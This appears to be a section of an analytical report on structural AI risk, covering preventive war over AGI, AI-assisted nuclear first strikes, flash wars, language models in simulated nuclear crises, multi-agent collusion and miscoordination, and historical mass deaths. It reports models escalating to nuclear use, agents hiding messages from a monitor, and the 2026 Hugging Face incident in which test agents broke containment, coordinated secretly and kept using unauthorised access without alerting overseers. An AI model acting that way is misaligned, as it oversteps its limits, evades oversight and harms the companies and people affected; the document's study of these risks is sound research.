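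Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress provides no equally clear signal. A project can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Sabotage may also fail, since a developer can rebuild a data centre or train its model somewhere else, and the saboteur risks retaliation. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

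A commenter defending the proposal replied that a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement would stand out, and that this stage would probably last months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, expresses doubt that states could monitor such red lines or that sabotage would work.

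The strongest point in the proposal's favour is that states may attack whether or not anyone recommends it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* observes that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. But a strong motive to attack is dangerous when sabotage is unreliable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes remains. Stability also requires that the threat alone be enough to deter. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other, so both do.

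Wildeford and Delaney also thought that attacking data centres would seem unacceptable while training AI seems normal. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The taboo against such attacks now looks weaker, although hitting a company's buildings in the Gulf is much less dangerous than hitting them on American or Chinese soil. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes dropping threats of preventive war entirely and relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

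### Whether nuclear forces would survive

Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI could help a state find its rival's hidden submarines and missile launchers. Tan's comparison of the AGI race to a nuclear standoff shows why this matters. In the standoff, a state that doesn't strike stays safe, and one that strikes but fails to destroy all its rival's weapons suffers retaliation.

Suppose a country loses 10 units of value by striking first and another 100 if the enemy retaliates. If a first strike has a 10% chance of destroying every enemy weapon, it is worthwhile only if the gain from success exceeds (10 + 0.9 × 100) ÷ 0.1, or 1,000 units. If AI raises that chance to 80%, the gain has to exceed only (10 + 0.2 × 100) ÷ 0.8, or 37.5 units.

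The danger is greater if waiting is also risky. Suppose a state sees a 50% chance that its rival will strike first and do 100 units of damage. It then expects to lose 50 by waiting. If striking first has an 80% chance of success and an average loss of 30, it is the better option even when there is no prize for winning. Two governments that want peace could each reason this way.

It isn't clear that AI could make a disarming strike anywhere near this reliable. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks it couldn't. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks, while the attacker can never rehearse the whole operation. Fearon therefore expects nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to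 each other and worries more about AI helping small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

Another contributor, Karl Mueller, notes that leaders act on what they believe. In the example above, a government that wrongly thinks its rival has an 80% chance of disarming it has as much reason to act quickly as one that is right. Such mistakes are likely, because AI systems are much harder to count and assess than missiles. Fearon's argument is therefore better evidence that a first strike would fail than that nobody would try one.

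### Flash wars

Critch describes an even faster route in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, each hoping to deter the other from attacking. In one version, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone.

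In the other version, each country puts people in charge of responding and publicly orders them to retaliate with full force if the system reports an attack. A system malfunctions, the people believe the false alarm, and everyone dies anyway. Having humans in the loop makes no difference because their only information comes from the system and they have orders not to hesitate.

Those orders have some logic. A threat of annihilation deters an enemy only if the enemy expects the other side to carry it out. An operator who might stop to think is useful in a false alarm, but also makes the threat less believable. Payne, a scholar of strategy, cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

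Human discretion has helped before. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. He could do this because he had reasons to doubt the system and a few minutes to consider them. AI could remove these advantages if it shortens the time available or if officers trust it more than Petrov trusted the Soviet system.

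Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and they think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The events in Critch's second story would not break the seven states' promise, so the promise alone gives limited protection.

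Critch accepts that people could call either story an accident, and that a more reliable detector would make the war less likely. But the malfunction kills everyone only because both countries rely on threats of annihilation for their safety. Under the counting rule used earlier, the war would count towards the attributable shares of both accident and structure.

### Cheaper fighting

Autonomous weapons could let a government fight a war and lose machines instead of soldiers. Fearon's work on why rational states go to war helps show when this could lead to war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a war, and would suffer losses worth 20 whether it won or not. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split, which gives them 50 each. If autonomous weapons reduce each side's losses to 5, each expects 55 from fighting,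 and no division of the territory can give both that much.

In this example, the states reject an equal split largely because of overconfidence. If both correctly put their chances at 50%, each would expect only 45 from the cheaper war and would still accept the split. Cheap weapons are therefore most dangerous when neither side can judge the other's strength, and AI may also make that judgment harder. Between nuclear powers, though, robots don't reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation, so the cheaper war would start only if both sides expected to keep it small.

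Critch imagines such a war growing slowly, as each side reluctantly builds more robots to kill the other's citizens and leaders until nobody is left. He thinks a slow war is less likely than a flash war to end in extinction because it gives people more chances to make peace.

Arms control could limit these weapons, but inspectors would have trouble checking compliance. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could distinguish a banned SS-20 missile from an identical-looking SS-25 by measuring the neutrons it emitted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that no comparable measurement exists for the dangers of an AI system.

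### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies tested how today's AI models make or recommend decisions in a crisis, and their results look very different. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose from a list of responses to written scenarios.

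| | Payne, February 2026 | Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | Eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2 |
| Task | Play a crisis against another model, for up to 40 turns | Recommend one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use |
| Amount of data | 21 games, 329 turns | 151 scenarios on four nuclear topics, 380,560 responses |
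| Nuclear threats or posturing | At least one side in every game; both sides in 95% | 8% to 22% of escalation responses, depending on the model |
| Nuclear use | Tactical weapons in 86% of games for Claude, 79% for Gemini, 64% for GPT-5.2 | Under 2% of escalation responses for every model |

Part of the gap comes from counting nuclear use over whole games. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would give a chance of about 27% over a whole game. That is still far below the 64% for GPT-5.2, which took both tests.

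The setup probably explains much of the rest. Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, and the games ended with a winner and a loser. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all those with one.

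No model in Payne's games chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. Payne's main text attributes the other two wars to a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one without telling the opponent, but in some footnotes he describes GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war itself. If the main text is right, those two wars resemble Critch's flash war, except that GPT-5.2 was already making extreme choices when the accidents happened.

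A single answer is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses.

The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models were especially aggressive when playing the United States. Some of the variation may reflect real doctrine. Pakistan, for example, openly threatens early nuclear use. But the conflicting results for the United States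 suggest that the form of the test has a large effect.

Neither experiment compared the models with people, but a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues did. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, it found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Fujimoto and Benz summarise another set of simulations, in which some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. That result is evidence about misalignment more than about escalation between obedient systems.

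These simulations don't show how a government would behave. The models have no population to lose, and they may treat the crisis as a game or recognise that someone is testing them. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what diplomats do. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation responses, mostly to combine options or attach conditions. Evidence is missing on how officials would use a model's advice. They might follow it, ignore it, or use it to justify what they already wanted to do.

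### Whether AI could keep the peace

AI could also make war less likely. Faster economic growth might reduce conflict over scarce resources, and AI could help states monitor arms control agreements or make promises they can't easily break. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that wars mostly start because states misread each other. She wants governments to use AGI to simulate crises and predict how a rival will interpret a blockade or sanctions. Even rivals could share methods for such simulations without revealing their secrets.

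Kreps therefore thinks the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, and that getting through it quickly could be safer than prolonging it. Her argument depends on states being able to see roughly how advanced their rivals are, and she accepts that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, expects fast competition to make developers cut corners, which would leave governments relying on less trustworthy systems.

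Payne's games offer a small test of her hope that AI would reduce misreading. The models usually predicted their opponents' moves fairly well, but some of their worst errors came just before a deadline. In one game Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of empty threats, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. Better systems may make fewer such errors. Still, a system whose forecasts are usually right could be dangerous if leaders trust it in the rare crisis where it is wrong.

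### How much risk war adds

Great powers have not fought each other directly since 1945, or since 1953 if China counted as a great power when it fought the United States in Korea. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a run of years without war into a forecast. After 81 such years, it gives a chance of 10 ÷ (81 + 10 + 1), or about 11%, that a war will start in the next ten. Starting the count in 1953 gives 12%. The Jeffreys prior, a different standard assumption about the chance of war before any data, gives about 6%. Including earlier centuries, when great powers fought much more often, would raise the estimate, while giving more weight to nuclear deterrence might lower it.

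These base rates say nothing about AI. To find what AI adds, we can use

added risk = rise in the chance of war × chance that such a war is catastrophic.

Suppose AI raises the chance of a great-power war from 10% to 15%. If one such war in five kills a tenth of humanity, AI adds 5 points × 20%, or 1 percentage point, to the risk of a disaster that large. If one such war in a hundred ends in existential catastrophe, AI adds only 0.05 percentage points of existential risk.

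War's share of the total risk therefore depends on the threshold. If all other AI dangers together carried a 10% risk at both thresholds, war would make up about 9% of the risk of losing a tenth of humanity (1 percentage point out of 11), but about 0.5% of the existential risk.

The formula leaves out the possibility that AI also makes wars deadlier. If AI doubled the chance of a war being existential from 1% to 2%, total existential risk from war would rise from 0.1% (10% × 1%) to 0.3% (15% × 2%). The increase would be 0.2 percentage points, four times the earlier figure.

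Some researchers seem to expect much worse. The median respondent in the 2020 survey of specialists attributed at least 10% of the existential risk from AI to war. If the total existential risk is 10%, war would have to add at least one percentage point. If the chance of war rose by 5 points, one in five of the extra wars would have to be existential. War alone would account for Christiano's 9% chance of most humans dying from causes other than takeover only under more extreme assumptions, such as a 30% chance of war and a 30% chance that such a war killed most people.

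Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the chance of preventive war is evidence against numbers this high, but it doesn't cover flash wars. Base rates can't rule out flash wars, since no past war involved weapons that could make AI-assisted decisions in seconds. How much of the risk from war is existential depends even more on how many people could survive one.

### Whether to count war as misuse

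A government that orders an attack with AI-guided weapons fits the usual definition of misuse. That label seems right when a state uses a decisive lead in AI to conquer its neighbours, because the conquest wouldn't happen under a more peaceful leader.

"Misuse" is a much worse description of a state that strikes because it fears losing its nuclear forces. In the earlier example, waiting meant a loss of 50 and striking a loss of 30, and a kinder leader with the same beliefs would face the same losses. This war is therefore structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, even though somebody ordered the strike. Critch's flash wars are even further from misuse, because neither country wanted to attack.

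A preventive war over AGI falls between misuse and structural risk. The attacker chooses to fight, but it does so because it expects its rival to misuse AGI to dominate it. If states could trust each other with the technology, they would have no reason to attack, so reducing either the likelihood of misuse or the distrust could prevent the war. Someone who counts every deliberate attack as misuse would classify little besides flash wars as structural, and could therefore attribute a much smaller share of the risk to structural causes based on the same forecasts.

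## Failures that arise when many AI systems interact

Critch's flash wars begin with a malfunction, but AI systems can also cause trouble together when each works as designed. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon, reacting to each other, priced a biology textbook at $24 million. Suppose one seller's program always charges 0.2% less than a rival to win customers, while the rival's program always charges 27% more than the first seller because the rival has better reviews. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they multiply the price by about 1.27 each round, so a $100 book passes $24 million after 53 rounds.

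*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), whose 44 authors include Kulveit, mentions the textbook as a harmless example of a more serious problem. Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, and such tests can miss dangers that appear only when systems interact. The report also cites theoretical work in which capable agents that serve their own users faithfully, and have very similar goals, still produce disastrous outcomes. That work proves such outcomes are possible but does not show that they are likely.

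### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, even though another outcome would have helped at least one of them and hurt none. *Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition, such as between rival shops.

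To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. Either rule clears the road if everyone follows it. The two specialised models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40.

Shared resources are a common source of conflict. Suppose five boats fish a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. If every boat takes 10 tonnes a month, they can fish forever. If one boat takes 20 instead, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and the boats empty the lake in the third.

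Language models have often failed to manage shared resources. In a 2024 benchmark called GovSim, Piatti and colleagues had 15 models manage fisheries, pastures and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models avoided collapse in only 54% of runs. MIT Media Lab's *Intelligence is in the interaction* describes another simulated fishery, where most agents eventually cut back but failed to coordinate when they did so, and a single agent's heavy fishing could undo a fragile recovery. When the researchers added a protocol that passed agents signals about how the others were adapting, the agents still crashed the fish population, but they then slowed down at about the same time and it recovered.

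Pricing programs can collude without a secret agreement. A program that learns by trial and error can discover that high prices earn more, even if nobody told it to collude. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price and €500 a day in a price war, and a station that undercuts its rival earns €1,800 a day until the rival responds. If the rival takes a week, undercutting brings in an extra €5,600. If the rival's software responds within an hour, undercutting brings in an extra €33 or so, and each day of the price war that follows costs the station €500 in lost earnings.

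German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted it. Margins didn't rise at stations without competitors, which counts against the explanation that the software just predicted demand better.

Language models can also collude. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models playing rival firms learned to divide markets between them and keep prices above the competitive level, without being told to collude. It also cites work suggesting that telling models not to collude may fail when collusion is profitable, but that enforcing rules externally while the agents act can reduce collusion.

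Monitoring AI agents' messages may not be enough to catch hidden communication between them. Motwani and colleagues asked language models to hide messages in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do this. Because the researchers asked for the hidden messages, the experiment does not measure how often models would choose to send them.

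Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, most of which can contribute to more than one type of failure.

| Risk factor | How it causes harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hide or distort what they know | A trading agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Small errors grow as agents pass them on | After GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles eight times, its correct answers about them fell from 96% to under 60% |
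| Selection pressures | People keep and copy agents that beat rivals, including ruthless ones | Over simulated generations, Claude agents cooperated 80–90% of the time, Gemini agents often under 60% |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a loop | The two Amazon pricing programs |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't trust promises, or bind themselves to threats | Ransomware works better if the hacker can guarantee to restore the data |
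| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Separate chemistry tools could together design dangerous compounds |
| Multi-agent security | Attacks spread through connections between agents | One malicious image could compromise a simulated network of up to a million agents |

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates are out of date. But better models won't necessarily fix all three types of failure. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when agents have only a split second to decide. Conflict and collusion happen because agents gain from them, and more capable agents may be better at pursuing those gains.

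### Agreement that looks like confirmation

Having several reviewers check important work helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of the faults in a piece of software. Three reviewers with unrelated weaknesses would together miss only 0.1%. But if half of the missed faults are ones that every copy of the model misses, three copies would together miss about 5%, and adding a hundred more would barely lower that figure.

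Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls this kind of correlated failure "monoculture collapse" and warns that a supervisor can't easily tell it from real agreement, because every agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence and none reports a problem. The common practice of using one language model to judge another's work has the same weakness.

Using models from different companies may not prevent them from making the same mistakes. Gradient Institute cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Some of the difference probably comes from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. But errors were most correlated among the largest and most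 accurate models, which people are most likely to trust with important work.

### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times as high as at the same time the day before, as high-frequency trading programs bought and sold. Later research summarised by Hammond and colleagues concluded that these programs didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

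The fall in stock-index futures stopped when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in one important contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover, and the market regained most of the loss that afternoon. Exchanges later cancelled many trades made at absurd prices.

The crash is evidence that interacting programs can do damage faster than people can respond, and that a very short pause can stop them. The pause worked because trading in that contract went through one exchange, which had already installed the safeguard and had the authority to use it. The exchanges could also undo some of the damage, which wouldn't be possible if the programs had been running a hospital's power supply.

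### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later cited the break-in when it slowed its training. Researchers from Redwood and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none could have achieved alone.

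Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes thousands of agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says that out of roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Many recognised that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment, but most carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to delete or reboot Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", yet kept using the access it had gained. The two articles give different agent counts because they describe different things.

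In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no group of advanced AI agents that had shown collective goals or abilities posing an obvious risk. The Hugging Face incident is a good candidate for the first case. It's weaker evidence that individually safe systems become dangerous together, because many of these agents knowingly broke the rules. The remark about peers suggests that being in a group made them more likely to do so. A better test would run the same agents without the message board and count how many still tried to break in.

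These agents were still in testing, and agents already in commercial use might behave differently. The petrol stations and the flash crash did involve deployed programs, but much simpler ones. Anthropic has identified tendencies in current frontier models that can cause unexpected failures across a system of agents, and warns that quirks harmless in one agent might add up to harm in a group. It found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers. This weakness is worrying if companies plan to let their agents negotiate with other companies' agents for months at a time.

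### What a catastrophe would require

None of these failures came close to killing a large part of humanity. Hammond and colleagues deliberately chose examples smaller in scale than the stories by Critch and Russell. A similar failure could become catastrophic only if very many agents were involved, acted faster than people could respond, and controlled things people need to live. Anything that might stop them would also have to be missing or fail.

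The number of agents is growing. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that groups of agents will become more common because they do better work. In one of Anthropic's internal tests of research ability, a group outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) notes that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on a single task. That many agents would be more dangerous spread across banks, ports and power companies than inside one company, because a fault they share could disrupt several essential services at once.

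Some failures grow exponentially, so the speed of the response matters. In the experiment with the malicious image, the number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If every compromised agent passes the attack to one new agent per minute, the number of compromised agents doubles each minute and exceeds a million after 20 minutes. An automatic cut-off after 10 minutes would limit the damage to about 1,000 agents, while a person who needed 15 minutes to find the problem would face about 33,000.

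The harm those agents could do depends on their access. Hammond and colleagues reported that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare in 2025, though some traded assets worth millions of dollars or recommended actions to military commanders. They expected agents to spread to energy, transport and other critical infrastructure, where a failure could kill people directly.

Stopping the agents could also be harder than pausing a stock exchange. Someone has to notice the failure, know which agents to stop, and have the authority to stop them in every organisation and country involved. Switching the agents off could also cause its own emergency, for example if a city's food deliveries depend on them and nobody remembers how to organise the deliveries by hand. This resembles the last stage of the Production Web, where people can no longer safely shut down the companies that harm them.

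Even if all of this happened, it might not be an existential catastrophe. A long blackout across several continents could kill huge numbers of people, but survivors could rebuild unless something else prevented it. Such a failure would probably be most likely to threaten everyone if it set off a nuclear war or happened after people had already lost the ability to run their economies without AI. In both cases, the interaction between agents would be only one of the causes.

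### Whether better engineering is enough

Pierucci and colleagues are more hopeful about prevention, because developers design the conditions under which agents interact. They choose which agents can message each other, what the agents remember, and whether they act in turn or all at once. If an arrangement produces herding or collusion, researchers can reproduce the problem in a simulation and change one condition at a time to find out what prevents it. The fishery experiment fits this approach, since changing the protocol allowed the fish to recover.

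Developers can also change the agents. VentureBeat's *Google finds that AI agents learn to cooperate when trained against* describes a Google team that trained agents against a mix of opponents, some learning and some following fixed rules. The agents learned to adapt to each opponent and cooperate, without hardcoded rules. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planned to train its models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. On this view, engineers can make interacting agents safer by learning from failures, as they did with aircraft and electricity grids.

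The main reply is that often nobody can install the fix. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. A company that runs every agent in a system can change any of them. Several companies that share a platform can agree on rules, but none can control the others' agents. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. The flash crash happened in a setting much like the shared platform, where an exchange could stop everyone from trading, but the open internet has no equivalent body to stop an equally fast failure.

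Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, likewise argue that safety will depend on the environment the agents share, so making each model well behaved isn't enough. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to do too little about that environment, because many of these problems are collective action problems. A firm that slows down its own trading agents loses business, while everyone benefits from the more stable market. Davenport thinks people can't keep track of more than about ten agents and wants governments to outlaw large swarms. Such a ban would require the same kind of cooperation between countries as any other limit on an AI race.

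Even with better institutions, engineers would still face the problem that what helps agents cooperate can also help them collude. The signals that helped fishing agents jointly limit their catch could help petrol stations keep prices high, and an agent that has learned to cooperate with strangers may cooperate with them against its owner's customers. Whether cooperation is safe depends on who is left out of it, so a developer who tests only whether agents cooperate could reduce conflict but increase collusion.

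## What past mass deaths and climate change suggest

AI has not yet caused mass deaths, so part of the case for structural risk rests on precedent. One argument is that if most of the largest losses of life in history came from systems and circumstances rather than villains, an AI catastrophe probably would too. Another draws on climate change, the usual comparison for structural risk.

### The argument from past mass deaths

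Few people seem to have made the argument about mass deaths in print. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, comes closest. He used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour to find 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Eleven events since 1500 each killed at least 1% within a decade. All were wars, famines or epidemics, and many had several causes. He concludes that people who want fewer catastrophes should work on "more systemic upstream causes" as well as immediate ones.

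That supports the weaker claim that structure contributes to most catastrophes, but it doesn't show that deliberate harm matters less. Of the 85 events, 33 were wars and six were systems of forced labour, so 46% involved deliberate violence or coercion. Steinhardt's worry about AI also has little to do with structure. He points out that AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly and perhaps coordinate in much larger groups than humans can. From history alone, he estimates a 5% chance of an event killing a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. He expects AI to add another 10 percentage points, which he doesn't divide by cause.

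Other authors reach a similar conclusion without counting deaths. Liu, Lauta and Maas argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that it is unhelpful to focus on explosive disasters that could kill everyone at once. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how many AI failures could reinforce each other until society can't recover. Both papers are about dangers that researchers may be overlooking, but that doesn't show the dangers are large.

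### Eight disasters, classified twice

To make the argument about past deaths easier to judge, the table classifies eight disasters by two rules. Under the strict rule, a disaster is structural only if nobody intended it and no single person or government could have prevented most of the deaths. Under the loose rule, it is structural if it would have been far smaller without the trade, rivalries, institutions or incentives of the time. The death tolls are ranges that historians commonly give, and some classifications are debatable.

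| Event | Deaths (millions) | Main causes | Structural by the strict rule | Structural by the loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 75–200 | Plague, trade routes, earlier famine | Yes | Yes |
| Depopulation of the Americas after 1492 | 10–100 | Smallpox and other new diseases, conquest, forced labour | Disputed | Yes |
| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–1864 | 20–30 | Religious uprising, famine, weak government, reprisals | No | Yes |
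| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15–22 | Alliances, arms races, mobilisation plans, leaders' gambles | Disputed | Yes |
| Influenza pandemic, 1918–1920 | 17–100 | New virus, troop movements, crowded camps | Yes | Probably |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 70–85 | German and Japanese conquest, genocide, economic depression, divided opponents | No | Yes |
| Bengal famine, 1943 | 0.8–3.8 | Wartime inflation, lost rice imports, cyclone, trade barriers, inadequate relief | No | Yes |
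| Great Leap Forward famine, 1958–1962 | 15–55 | Forced collective farming, false harvest reports, grain seizures | No | Yes |

Structure was probably a necessary cause of all eight disasters, but only the Black Death and the 1918 influenza clearly pass the strict rule. The Americas and the First World War are disputed. At the midpoint of each range, the eight events killed about 410 million people. The two epidemics account for 48% of those deaths, and adding the two disputed cases raises the share to 66%. The death tolls are so uncertain that the share for the two epidemics could be anywhere from 24% to 70%.

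The strict share is also misleading because it depends on disease. The Black Death meets the strict rule mainly because nobody in the fourteenth century knew what plague was or how to stop it, not because competition forced rulers to accept the risk. Without the two epidemics, no clear case remains, and disputed cases account for about a third of the remaining deaths.

The Americas are hard to classify. As Steinhardt notes, most of the deaths came from disease, and it's hard to see who could have kept Eurasian diseases out for good. If Columbus had stayed home, Pedro Álvares Cabral would probably still have landed in Brazil in 1500 on his way to India. But colonists chose to enslave people and drive them off their land, which made the epidemics deadlier. A historian's answer in the strict column will therefore depend on whether they stress disease (yes) or conquest (no).

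Competition among village officials contributed to the Great Leap Forward famine, but a handful of leaders could have changed the incentives behind it. Officials competed to report record harvests because an honest figure could end a career. The state then took its share of grain based on the inflated reports, and people starved. Mao's government had set up this contest, and it punished critics and kept exporting grain after the famine began. Deaths fell once the government retreated from the policy in the early 1960s.

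The Bengal famine is the closest of the eight cases to the economic stories about AI. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had nearly as much food in 1943 as in earlier years. Wartime spending had raised the price of rice far beyond what rural labourers could afford, and traders held back stocks because they expected it to rise further. In Sen's account, people starved because others outbid them. The same would have to happen near the end of Critch's Production Web. Other scholars think the harvest was much worse than Sen believed. Either way, the British authorities could have sent more food, so the famine fails the strict rule. But it shows that people can starve because of how a market works, without anyone wanting them dead, if the government doesn't step in.

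The loose rule does little to show which cause mattered most, because leaders' decisions would also pass it in at least four of the eight disasters. Without Hitler, the war he started in 1939 probably would not have happened, and it might also have been avoided if Britain, France and the Soviet Union had united against him early. The rule then counts all the same deaths under each cause, as in the earlier example of overlapping causes.

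The eight events aren't independent evidence either. The First World War helped spread the influenza and helped bring about the Second World War, whose death toll often includes the Bengal famine. Steinhardt's list similarly includes the Taiping Rebellion twice, once as a war and once as a famine.

### Which past events to compare AI with

Forecasters call the past cases they use for comparison a *reference class*, and the choice of class can decide the answer. A different selection of mass deaths, for example, makes extreme beliefs look like the main danger. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts intentional mass killings since 1800 and leaves out accidental famines and pandemics. It finds that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst, and fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of the deaths in its data. Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from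 malevolent actors* emphasises personality instead, noting that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits took part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history.

Excluding accidents favours an explanation based on what people wanted but doesn't guarantee it, because people also kill deliberately for land or money. The fanaticism essay attributes the deaths in Leopold II's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to geopolitical competition. It also finds competition for power in essentially all the atrocities, so someone applying the loose rule could use the same list to argue that nearly all of them were structural.

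The essay's more interesting reason for ignoring accidents is that people get better at preventing hunger and disease as technology improves, so the remaining harm increasingly depends on what powerful actors want. If that's right, even a perfect count of past deaths would overstate how much circumstances will contribute to future ones. But better technology has not made states less afraid of each other. The governments that went to war in 1914 were among the most technically advanced in the world, and their railways let armies mobilize so quickly that it was risky to wait while a rival mobilized.

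History can also support the opposite conclusion about AI, that a single stronger agent is the main danger. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses past conquests as precedents for takeover by superintelligent AI, because a smarter and better organised newcomer usually reshapes its surroundings to suit itself. The depopulation of the Americas fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the structural explanation.

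None of the eight disasters came close to ending humanity. Steinhardt finds that a catastrophe ten times as deadly is roughly a tenth as likely, with a yearly chance of about 2% for one that kills 1% of people and 0.2% for one that kills 10%. Extending the pattern gives a 0.02% yearly chance of one that kills everybody, or one extinction every 5,000 years. At that rate, we would expect about 60 extinctions in the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. The pattern for wars and famines clearly doesn't hold for extinction.

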